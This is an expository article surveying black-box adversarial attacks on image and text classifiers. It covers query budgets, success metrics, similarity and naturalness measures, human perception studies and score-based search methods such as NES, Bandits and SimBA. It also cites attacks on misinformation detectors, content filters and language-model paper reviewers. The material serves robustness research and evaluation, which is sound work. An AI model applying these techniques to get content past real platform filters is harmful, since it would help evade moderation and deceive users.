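# Black-box adversarial attacks with few queries and natural-looking changes

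## What the attacker can see, ask and change

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong without changing its meaning or content for a person. Researchers described the effect in image classifiers in 2013 and have since produced adversarial examples for speech recognisers, malware detectors and text classifiers. The model under attack is called the victim model. Much of the early work assumed that the attacker had the victim's internal parameters and could use them to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel. Attackers rarely have this access to deployed systems. A company that sells image labelling over the internet, or runs a content filter behind a website, lets outsiders only send inputs and observe outputs. This is the black-box setting, and each input sent, together with the output received, is a query.

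*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports an early test on a commercial product, Google's Cloud Vision service. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues took a photograph for which the service returned "skiing" and "ski", and tried to make it return "dog", which was not among the original labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and changed it step by step towards the skiing photograph, keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final image looks like the skiers, and no pixel value differs from the original skiing photograph by more than a tenth of the full range. The service returned "dog" for it with a score of 91%.

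Changes to text look different, because a word cannot shift by a small amount. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) attacked classifiers that detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news. Their program, TREPAT, changed a propaganda classifier's decision by rewriting "we failed to recall that they know nothing at all about catholicism" as "we forgot that they don't have a clue about catholicism". BERT-ATTACK, an older program that swaps single words, changed the decision on another sentence by giving Sleipnir, the eight-legged horse of Norse myth, six legs. This rewrite changes a fact in the sentence, so it is not an adversarial example in the sense used here.

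Three conditions state the attacker's problem formally. Given an original input x, find an altered input x′ such that

- f(x′) ≠ f(x),
- similarity(x, x′) ≥ τ,
- the search sends at most B queries to f.

Here f(x) is the victim's decision on x, τ is a threshold that the evaluator sets, and B is the query budget. Work on images usually replaces the similarity with a distance. For example, *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) requires ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ distance, ε is the most that any single pixel value can change, so ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets every value move by up to 5% of the range. Both formulas are only proxies for a person's judgement that the input is still the same.

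A targeted attack replaces the first condition with f(x′) = t for a class t chosen in advance, as with the dog, and is much harder. In an untargeted attack, "wrong" can mean different from f(x) or different from the input's true label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, uses the true label. The two definitions agree if the test uses only inputs that the victim classifies correctly before the attack. Otherwise, the success rate may include errors the victim was already making.

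### Three restricted settings

Ilyas and colleagues start with a black-box setting in which the attacker may send any input and receives the probability of every class. They then define three more restricted settings. In the query-limited setting, the attacker still receives all the probabilities but may send only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the victim returns scores for only the top k classes, possibly just one, and the scores need not be probabilities; Cloud Vision worked this way. In the label-only setting, the victim returns the k most likely labels in order, without scores, as in a photo application that tags pictures. With k = 1, the attacker learns only the final decision.

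Ilyas and colleagues tested one attack per setting on the same image classifier, with ε = 0.05 and a random target class for each image. The query-limited attack estimates the missing gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed copies of the image, and the other two attacks build on it. The last column of the table below uses a price they cite from Clarifai, a company whose nudity detector cost upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

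| Setting | What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Partial information | Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label-only | Top label | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

In 2018, removing the last score multiplied the number of queries by more than fifty but lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. The label-only test used 100 images, while the others used 1,000.

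The query-limited setting restricts how many answers the attacker gets, whereas the other two restrict what each answer contains. The limit was loose in these tests, as the query-limited attack could make up to a million queries before it counted as a failure. A real service may well impose both kinds of restriction. Przybyła and colleagues come closer to that by allowing only 50 queries per text, but their attacker still sees the classifier's confidence as a number. That makes the attacker better informed than most, and they acknowledge that a user of a real platform would typically learn only that a post was rejected. They deliberately kept the number so that their method would serve the platforms that run such filters and not the people trying to get past them.

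Extra information should never hurt an attacker, who can ignore it, but published attacks that use more information sometimes do worse than those that use less. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for the partial-information setting, by Ilyas and colleagues, and built a second by adapting the Square attack, a random search that normally uses the full set of scores. With up to 100,000 queries and only the top score visible, the adapted attack clearly beat the older one but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses labels alone. Because few people have tried to exploit the scores that remain visible, weak results in this setting are poor evidence that withholding most of the scores protects a model.

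### What counts as a query, and who sets the limit

An attacker makes queries while searching for an adversarial example. In a contest, a submission is the file an entrant hands in after that search. It may hold hundreds of altered inputs, each the product of many queries. A rule that allows ten submissions does not limit the number of queries unless the organisers cap it separately. The two counts can differ greatly, because some text attacks send several thousand queries to produce a single adversarial example. A post "submitted" to a social network counts as a query here, because the attacker can learn from the platform's reaction.

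Budgets also differ in whether they apply to each input or to the whole attack. With 50 queries per text, a run over 400 texts may send up to 20,000 queries to one classifier. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) instead sets a total of 150,000 queries for an entire attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute for the victim and then computes adversarial examples on the substitute. Readers need to know how many inputs such a total covers, because it allows 1,500 queries per image for 100 images but only 15 per image for 10,000. An attacker with many inputs to alter benefits from training a substitute once and reusing it, while an attacker with a single input does not.

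The most obvious reason to assume a query budget is price. At Clarifai's rate, a million queries cost $2,400. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) adds the delay of each call and providers' rate limits. Sending many queries also risks discovery, since a service that keeps a query history can recognise a long series of near-identical inputs and stop the search. Przybyła and colleagues expect a platform to block a user who sends thousands of variants of one message.

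For social media they put the ceiling at 10 to 100 posts a day. The platforms do not disclose their limits, so this rough estimate relies on the help pages of Simplified and Buffer, two companies that sell tools for scheduling posts. With a budget of 50 queries per text, an attacker could work through two texts a day at the higher limit, or one every five days at the lower. The 2.7 million queries of the 2018 label-only attack would take about 74 years at the higher limit.

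Some attackers have no query limit. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs encrypted on the attacker's own hardware, where the provider protects the parameters but cannot limit the number of queries.

### How papers report results

Papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds a valid adversarial example within the query budget. Many also report the mean or median number of queries. Others, especially those on label-only attacks, fix the number of queries and report how small the change to the input is at that point. These measures can rank attacks differently. In an invented example, two attacks run on the same 100 images with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 60 images after 50 queries each, while attack B succeeds on 90 images after 300 queries each.

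| Measure (invented figures) | Attack A | Attack B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 1,000 queries | 60% | 90% | B |
| Success rate at 100 queries | 60% | 0% | A |
| Mean queries, successes only | 50 | 300 | A |
| Mean queries, failures counted as 1,000 | 430 | 370 | B |
| Median queries, failures counted as 1,000 | 50 | 300 | A |
| Mean size of change, successes only | 0.02 | 0.04 | A |

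Part of Attack A's advantage may arise because the average covers only successful attacks, which leaves out the 40 hard images on which it failed. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every failed attack as having used the full query limit.

In the paper that introduces the STROKE attack, the ranking of attacks depends on the measure used. STROKE paints thin rectangles over a small part of an image. The paper compares it with IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches, and Patch-RS, which searches at random for a single patch. On ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with changes to a nominal 2% of the image and a limit of 5,000 queries, STROKE succeeded more often than IMPACT (96.8% against 94.2%) but needed slightly more queries on average (700 against 676). In a rerun on identical hardware, IMPACT used about half as many queries as Patch-RS (839 against 1,557) but took longer per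 image (22.5 seconds against 0.8).

For text the choice of measure matters even more, because many papers include similarity in the result. The BODEGA score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies decision change by similarity of meaning and by similarity of spelling. Przybyła and colleagues ran five attacks on a propaganda classifier. The TREPAT variant that substitutes whole rephrasings changed the decision for 56% of the texts, the highest rate of the five, but had the lowest BODEGA score, 0.156. BERT-ATTACK changed the decision for only 35% but scored 0.231, matching the highest score.

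### What makes a comparison unfair

Suya and colleagues object above all to papers that compare attackers with unequal knowledge. Their main example is ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogate models, which the attacker owns and uses as stand-ins for the victim. In its original evaluation, ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than the Square attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square attack the same four surrogates and used them in the simplest way they could. They crafted adversarial examples on the surrogates, tried these on the victim, and ran the Square attack only where they failed. This cut the average from 2,317 queries to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF, and the success rate was 100%, compared with 97.7%. ODS-RGF had done better in the original comparison because it had surrogates and the Square attack did not.

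The measure used to compare attacks can also mislead. Among label-only attacks, BayesOpt chooses each new query by fitting a statistical model to past answers. It outperforms RayS, a simpler attack, when both are limited to few queries, but RayS does much better when they are compared by computing time on the attacker's own machine. Suya and colleagues call for reporting runtime alongside query counts, since some attackers are short of queries and others of computing time. They also object to the usual practice of stopping all surrogate-only attacks after the same number of steps. One such attack went from under 20% success to nearly 80% when they let it run longer.

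Attacks are hard to compare on easy tests. In an untargeted test, the Square attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which is random noise sent before the model has returned any answer. Such images raise every attack's success rate without measuring how well it searches. Suya and colleagues recommend targeted attacks, smaller perturbation budgets, and victim models trained on adversarial examples to resist them (adversarial training). Their experiments cover only image classifiers, and they warn that there is little evidence that the rankings carry over to security-critical uses such as malware detection.

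Later work has followed this advice in part, most clearly by testing attacks on harder victims. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested recent attacks against nine defended models and found that adversarial training alone stopped most of the attacks, which suggests that high success rates on undefended models had overstated how strong they were. *GreedyPixel* (2025) also includes defended victims. It states what each competing attack relies on and gives all of them the same perturbation budget and a limit of 20,000 queries. But it still compares pure transfer attacks, which send no queries during the search, with attacks that combine surrogates with scores.

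*BlackboxBench* (2023) sorted 29 query-based attacks by the feedback they use. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) shows why such sorting should be routine. It tested eleven attacks on classifiers that read ballots and found that measured robustness depended heavily on the attacker's access. The paper attributes the Square attack's strength to its use of scores, names a separate winner among the label-only attacks, and finds transfer-based attacks generally ineffective. A single ranking of all eleven would not have separated the quality of each method from the access it was given. Such mixed comparisons still appear. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), for example, claims a significant margin over the state of the art from a table that mixes transfer attacks, surrogate-assisted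 attacks and attacks without surrogates.

Gupta and colleagues report runtime on matched hardware, as the survey recommended. Their attack, STROKE, stops adding rectangles once the average coverage over a batch of images reaches the area limit, so an individual image can exceed the nominal 1% or 2%. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) holds every attack to 1,000 queries, but this limit doesn't count the computation needed to prepare an attack. One rival, CDMA, first has to train an image-generating model. Training it in full on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, required so much computation that the paper uses a shortened run and leaves the result out of its main comparison.

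## How similarity and naturalness are measured

The similarity condition in the attacker's problem can mean any of three requirements, and an input can meet one and fail the others. The altered input may have to stay close to the original, with few pixels or characters changed. It may have to keep its meaning, so that a person would still give it the same label. Or it may have to look authentic, so that a person who has never seen the original does not suspect tampering.

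*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates several constraints on altered text with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes only one word and the line still reads well, but its meaning is different. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect tampering because "gonna" was first recorded in 1806. A version with "5umm3r's" and a badly garbled "compare" is still readable, but its spelling is far from the original. The paper also lists correct grammar as a separate constraint.

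Which requirements an altered text must meet depends on the attacker's purpose. A phishing email has to look authentic, but people who download an illegal copy of a document know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and do not mind as long as they can read it. A change that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a text that a classifier must sort as Modern or Early Modern English.

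### Measures for images

The L-infinity (ℓ∞) distance records only the largest change to any pixel value. The other common image distance, L2, combines all the changes, δ = x′ − x:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

When colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one white pixel black gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 distance of only 1.7. Shifting every value in a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels by 0.05 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of about 19. Neither distance depends on the pattern of the changes. Brightening the whole photograph by 0.05 gives the same two distances as adding or subtracting 0.05 at random, although brightening makes the picture slightly lighter and the random changes make it grainy.

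SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images window by window. For a window a in one image and the matching window b in the other,

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐb + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance, σₐb the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead passes both images through a trained neural network and adds up the weighted differences between their internal features, so identical images score 0. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, describes LPIPS as closer to human perception than traditional measures, but warns that no computed measure matches it perfectly.

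SSIM and LPIPS can give different results for the same images. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests two variants of an attack at equal strength. SSIM stayed around 0.96 for both, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other, whose changes the paper describes as more apparent. LPIPS can also understate distortion. JPEG compression left significant artefacts but received lower LPIPS values than the attack.

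SSIM can also be low when a change is hard to see. *Anti-I2V* (2026) protects photographs against misuse in fake videos by altering them in a colour space designed around human vision. It had the lowest SSIM of the six methods compared (0.80, against 0.82 to 0.86 for the others), but the paper argues that people notice its colour changes less than this figure suggests. Its LPIPS value, the third best, gives some support to this argument, which also favours the paper's own method.

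Some attacks have no original image to compare with. NatADiff generates a new image from a class label, so SSIM and LPIPS would compare two different pictures of the same kind of object, as *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) notes. Researchers can instead use NIQE or BRISQUE, which measure how far a single image departs from the usual statistics of photographs, so lower values are better. In that paper's tests, the clean photographs had a NIQE of 5.64, while images from the paper's own attack scored between 4.90 and 5.74, depending on its settings. At the lower end, the altered images scored as more natural than the clean photographs, so a good NIQE value is weak evidence that a person would find nothing wrong.

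*DASH* (2025) reports FID alongside SSIM and LPIPS. FID compares the average and spread of features in two collections of images, so it cannot identify a single odd image. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine image measures because individual measures can disagree on adversarial images, and an attacker can optimise an image to score well on one of them.

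### Measures for text

Edit distance, usually the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. It doesn't measure meaning, so a change that makes a claim false can count as smaller than one that keeps the meaning. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023), which introduced the BODEGA score, reports two changes by BERT-ATTACK that show this. In a sentence about hurricane damage, BERT-ATTACK replaced "homes" with "houses", which takes two edits and keeps the meaning. It also replaced "1986" with "1987" in a claim about the film *Hannah and Her Sisters*, which takes only one edit but makes the claim false.

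Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close two words or texts are in meaning. A trained model turns each word or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Words that appear in similar contexts can have similar embeddings without being interchangeable. For example, TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps words for synonyms, rejects any swap whose cosine similarity is below 0.5, but it still turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

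Comparing whole texts adds another problem, because the unchanged words keep the score high. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) attacked language models that review scientific papers. The papers altered by TextFooler had a BERTScore (a similarity computed from word embeddings) of 0.99 with the originals.

Similarity scores from sentence embeddings match human ratings fairly well on ordinary sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 for the Universal Sentence Encoder on a standard test. But *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), which studies altered texts planted in training data, found no strong correlation between the same encoder's scores and human ratings, possibly because altered texts are all close to their originals, so only small differences in score separate good changes from bad ones. This finding helps the paper's case for its own method, which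 scored relatively low on the automatic measures.

BLEURT is a language model trained to rate how well one sentence conveys the meaning of another, from about 0 for unrelated sentences to about 1 for identical ones. Its training data includes pairs that contradict each other, so it should be more sensitive to an added "not" than edit distance is. Because BLEURT rates single sentences, Przybyła and colleagues score longer texts by pairing each sentence with the most similar one in the altered text and averaging the ratings. As a result, a damaging change to one sentence of a long article barely lowers the score. They also tried BERTScore and another type of sentence-comparison model, and found no decisive evidence that any of these measures was best.

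Perplexity measures fluency. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and for a text of N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Low perplexity means that the language model predicts the text well. The calculation doesn't use the original text, so changing "The film is good" to "The film is bad" can leave perplexity almost the same. Slang or an unusual surname can raise it even when the text is natural. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, perplexity varied so much between attacks and datasets that the values were hard to interpret.

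### Threshold, penalty and product

An evaluator who has chosen a measure can use it in three ways. A hard threshold, like τ in the attacker's problem, rejects every candidate whose similarity falls below it. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, a label-only attack on text classifiers, uses this form. A penalty subtracts the distance from the attacker's objective, as in g(x′) − λ × d(x, x′), where g is the progress towards a wrong decision, d the distance from the original, and λ the weight of the penalty. A product multiplies success by similarity:

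BODEGA score = confusion × semantic × character

The confusion score is 1 if the victim's decision changes and 0 if it does not. The semantic score is the BLEURT rating, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text.

The table applies all three rules to the same invented candidates. Its penalty columns use the confusion score as g and 1 minus the semantic score as d.

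| Candidate | Decision changes | Semantic | Character | Threshold: semantic ≥ 0.80 | Penalty, λ = 1 | Penalty, λ = 4 | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | Passes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.60 | Fails | 0.70 | −0.20 | 1 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| C | No | 0.98 | 0.99 | Passes, but attack fails | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0 |

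With a similarity threshold, an attacker gains nothing by making A more similar, and B gets no credit. With a penalty, the ranking depends on λ. At λ = 4, candidate C ranks above B, even though B fools the model and C does not. With the product, B gets partial credit and C gets none.

Przybyła and colleagues multiply the scores because they saw no good way to set a threshold. They ask how many words of a real news article an attacker can swap before the article loses its credibility, and the answer differs from task to task. But multiplying the scores also involves a judgement, since the character score lowers the result for a paraphrase even when the meaning is intact. SCPN, a program that paraphrases whole texts, changed the decision on 82% of news articles in their tests, averaged over four victim models, but had a BODEGA score of 0.00. Its semantic score was only 0.09, so the character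 score was not the only cause. DeepWordBug, which alters single characters, changed 33% of the decisions and scored 0.25. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) still uses the same three factors.

Przybyła and colleagues checked the score by hand on the 20 highest-scoring examples from each of four tasks, all made by BERT-ATTACK against a small neural network. They judged that 82.5% kept the original meaning. There were no failures in propaganda detection, one in hyperpartisan news, five in fact checking and eight in rumour detection. The successes include 15 examples in which the change affected only a few minor sentences of a longer text, such as "east Aleppo" becoming "south Aleppo". Counting these as failures would lower the figure to 64%. Because the check covers only the best-scoring examples, the share for typical ones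 is probably lower.

### Filtering before the query

Similarity and perplexity depend only on the texts or images themselves, so an attacker can compute them without querying the victim. Saxena's program lists synonyms for a word, discards those with the wrong part of speech, then those that fail the similarity threshold, and sends only the remaining versions to the victim. This saves queries but takes more computing time.

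The BODEGA score allows a stronger filter, because the attacker can compute two of its three factors before querying. The product of these two factors is the highest score a candidate can reach. An attacker who has already found candidate A, which scores 0.855, has no reason to query B, which cannot exceed 0.42. Candidate C could reach 0.97, so it is worth trying.

Human judgement is too slow and expensive to guide an attack's search. Morris and colleagues paid six cents for each rating of how well an example preserved meaning, and collected ten ratings per example. Judging one candidate this way costs $0.60, or 250 times Clarifai's price for a query. Human ratings can still help set the similarity threshold before the search, which is how Morris and colleagues used theirs.

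### What people notice

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which both swap words for synonyms. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one beside its original to ten paid raters. Raters scored how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the required score of 4 ("agree"). Morris and colleagues avoided asking whether the texts were "similar" because people tend to say yes when two sentences share most of their words. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer.

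In a separate test of suspicion, raters saw original and altered film reviews one at a time, in random order, and judged whether each was computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds at which people agreed that the meaning was preserved. They chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and added a grammar checker. With these limits, TextFooler's average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and raters spotted altered reviews only 58.8% of the time. The limits also sharply reduced the attack's success rate.

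| Dataset | Success with original limits | Success with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in attack success came from the limit on individual words. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, success on the Movie Review sentences rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it by one percentage point. The results show that BERT, the victim model, resists synonym swaps that keep the meaning. These attacks cannot produce good paraphrases, so the results do not show whether BERT would resist those too.

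TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler used looser limits. When these experiments applied the same strict thresholds to both attacks, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), although it needed an average of 4,432 queries, compared with 27 for TextFooler.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) widened the test to nine word-based attacks, more than 3,000 texts and 378 participants. Each participant read five altered and five original reviews in random order, and never saw both versions of the same review. For each review, participants chose a positive or negative label, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They mislabelled 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the originals, so the changes account for at most about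 17 percentage points of the first figure. They suspected computer changes in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

The results for single attacks show why meaning and authenticity need separate measures.

| Texts | Participants chose the correct label | Participants suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
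| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |

BAE uses a language model to propose words that fit the context. Its texts raised less suspicion than those of all but one of the other attacks, but participants labelled them barely better than chance. TextFooler mostly preserved the label but produced noticeably odd sentences. The number of altered words was linked to suspicion but not to whether participants chose the correct label, so limiting the number of altered words does not protect the label.

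Clarity ratings predicted suspicion much better. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Automatic grammar checking was a poor substitute for participants' judgement. The checker, which Morris and colleagues had also used, found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants reported errors in 38.9%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues used only English reviews of at most 50 words. They told participants at the start that a computer might have replaced words, which probably made them more watchful than casual readers. But watchfulness alone can't explain so large a gap between altered and original texts, since participants read both under the same conditions.

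The poor ratings reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the clumsiness of the programs. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who wrote the word swaps themselves succeeded in only 49% of cases when they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. Human raters have also contradicted automatic rankings, as in InCrediblAE, a 2024 contest built on the BODEGA framework.

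*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of images, with 346 participants. The study covered six attacks that have no limit on pixel distance. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images. After tests for colour blindness and comprehension, each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks.

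Real photographs need ratings too, because people doubt them. Their average rating in the first experiment was only 0.92. Fazlija and colleagues therefore call an attack imperceptible only if the average ratings of real and altered images differ by no more than 0.2 points. Their statistical test starts from the assumption that the difference is larger. The usual test starts from the assumption of no difference, so researchers with too few participants could miss a real difference and wrongly conclude that the images are indistinguishable.

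None of the six attacks passed. Fazlija and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to rate the pictures, as a possible inexpensive first check. It consistently flagged the altered images from four attacks but did not reliably flag those from the other two, whose changes people had noticed.

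## Searching images with confidence scores

An attacker who cannot compute the victim model's gradient can use its confidence scores to estimate which changes to an image would help fool it. The attacker changes the image slightly, queries the model again and checks whether the score moved in the right direction. Score-based attacks repeat this test, and differ mainly in which changes they try and how many queries they make before updating the image.

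### The margin loss

The attacker needs a single number for how close an image is to fooling the victim. The usual choice is the margin loss, the victim's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class:

L(x′, y) = f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′) over all classes k ≠ y

Here y is the correct class and f_k is the score for class k. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", its second choice. The margin loss is 0.50. A small change that moves the scores to 0.45 and 0.40 lowers the loss to 0.05. The classifier still chooses "cat", so an attacker who saw only labels would learn nothing from this query, but one who sees the scores can tell that the change helped. When the loss falls below zero, another class scores higher than "cat" and an untargeted attack has succeeded.

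For a targeted attack, the corresponding loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, found that this loss wasted queries on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They suspect that the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing during the search, so changes that lower one class's score cancel earlier changes that lowered another's. Their targeted attack therefore minimises −f_t + log Σ exp(f_k), which uses the scores of all classes and amounts to raising the victim's confidence in the target t.

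### Estimating the gradient from random probes

The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to change one colour value at a time. If F(x) is the score the attacker wants to raise for image x, (F(x + hv) − F(x)) / h approximates its slope in the direction v for a small step h. Inception v3, the target model in many of these tests, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values. Estimating the whole gradient once takes 268,204 queries, one for each value and one for the unchanged image. Testing each value in both directions takes 536,406.

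A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough to fool the victim model. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took a single step of size 0.05, using the correct gradient signs for a random 20% of coordinates and guessing the rest at random. About 60% of the signs were correct, since half the guesses are right by chance. The step fooled the model on more than 60% of images.

The query-limited attack by Ilyas and colleagues gets its rough estimate from natural evolution strategies (NES), an older method for optimising a function without its gradient. Each step works as follows:

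1. Draw 25 patterns of random noise, each as large as the image, and pair each with its negative to make 50 probes.
2. Add each probe to the current image, scaled down by σ = 0.001, and query the victim.
3. Multiply each probe by the score it received and combine the results into an estimate of the gradient.
4. Move every colour value by 0.01 in the direction that the estimate favours, and cut off any change that exceeds the perturbation budget.

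For n probes δ₁ to δₙ, the estimate is

∇F(x) ≈ (1 / σn) × Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ).

If a probe scores 0.1002 and its negative scores 0.1000, the pair adds 0.004 times the probe to the estimate. If both get the same score, they cancel. This method needs precise scores because a victim that rounded to three decimal places would return 0.100 for both probes in this example. Larger probes produce larger differences in score but a less accurate slope.

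Each step uses 50 queries, although the paper's pseudocode queries both signs of all n patterns, which would make it 100 for n = 50. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and steps of 0.01, a colour value needs five steps, or 250 queries, to reach its limit. The targeted attack on Inception v3 used a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

### Why large images cost more queries

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. An estimate built from m random directions in d dimensions has a cosine similarity of roughly √(m/d) with the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match. For 25 directions and an image with 268,203 colour values, the similarity is about 0.01. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the number of values, so the attacker needs four times as many random directions for an equally good estimate.

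In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, a standard estimation method, and that least squares is optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Any large saving in queries therefore has to come from prior knowledge about the gradient, and they identify two such "priors". First, the gradient changes little between steps, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 at the step size used for NES. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels.

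Tiles k pixels wide divide the number of unknown values by k². Tiles 6 pixels wide reduce Inception v3's 268,203 values to about 7,500 and raise the expected similarity for 25 directions from about 0.01 to 0.06. The actual gain is smaller because a tiled gradient only approximates the real one.

The attack that uses these priors, usually called Bandits, keeps a running guess of the gradient. In each round it makes two versions of the guess, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and queries one image for each. It shifts the guess towards the version that gave the better score, then moves the image in the direction of the new guess. Two queries per round are enough because the attack reuses information from earlier rounds.

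*Prior Convictions* compares the methods in untargeted attacks on Inception v3 under the ℓ∞ distance, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The last column covers only the images on which NES succeeded.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, running guess only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
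| Bandits, running guess and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the same images, the running guess alone needs 30% fewer queries than NES. It appears to save none when each attack's query count is averaged over its own successes, because it also succeeds on harder images where NES fails.

### One direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents SimBA, an attack that does not estimate a gradient. SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds a small step in that direction to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it discards the direction. An update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average.

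SimBA's directions are at right angles to each other, and it uses each one only once, so no change cancels or reinforces an earlier one. After T accepted steps of size α, the L2 distance from the original is exactly α√T, before any clipping to valid colour values. With the paper's step size of 0.2, 100 accepted steps give a distance of 2 and 400 give 4. An attacker who halves the step size can take four times as many steps for the same distance. Larger steps reduce the number of queries but increase the distance faster.

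In the basic version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. A variant, SimBA-DCT, uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, and starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. These waves produce broad light and dark areas instead of isolated dots. On ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a low-frequency wave lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of directions, compared with 73% for single colour values, and the average drop was larger.

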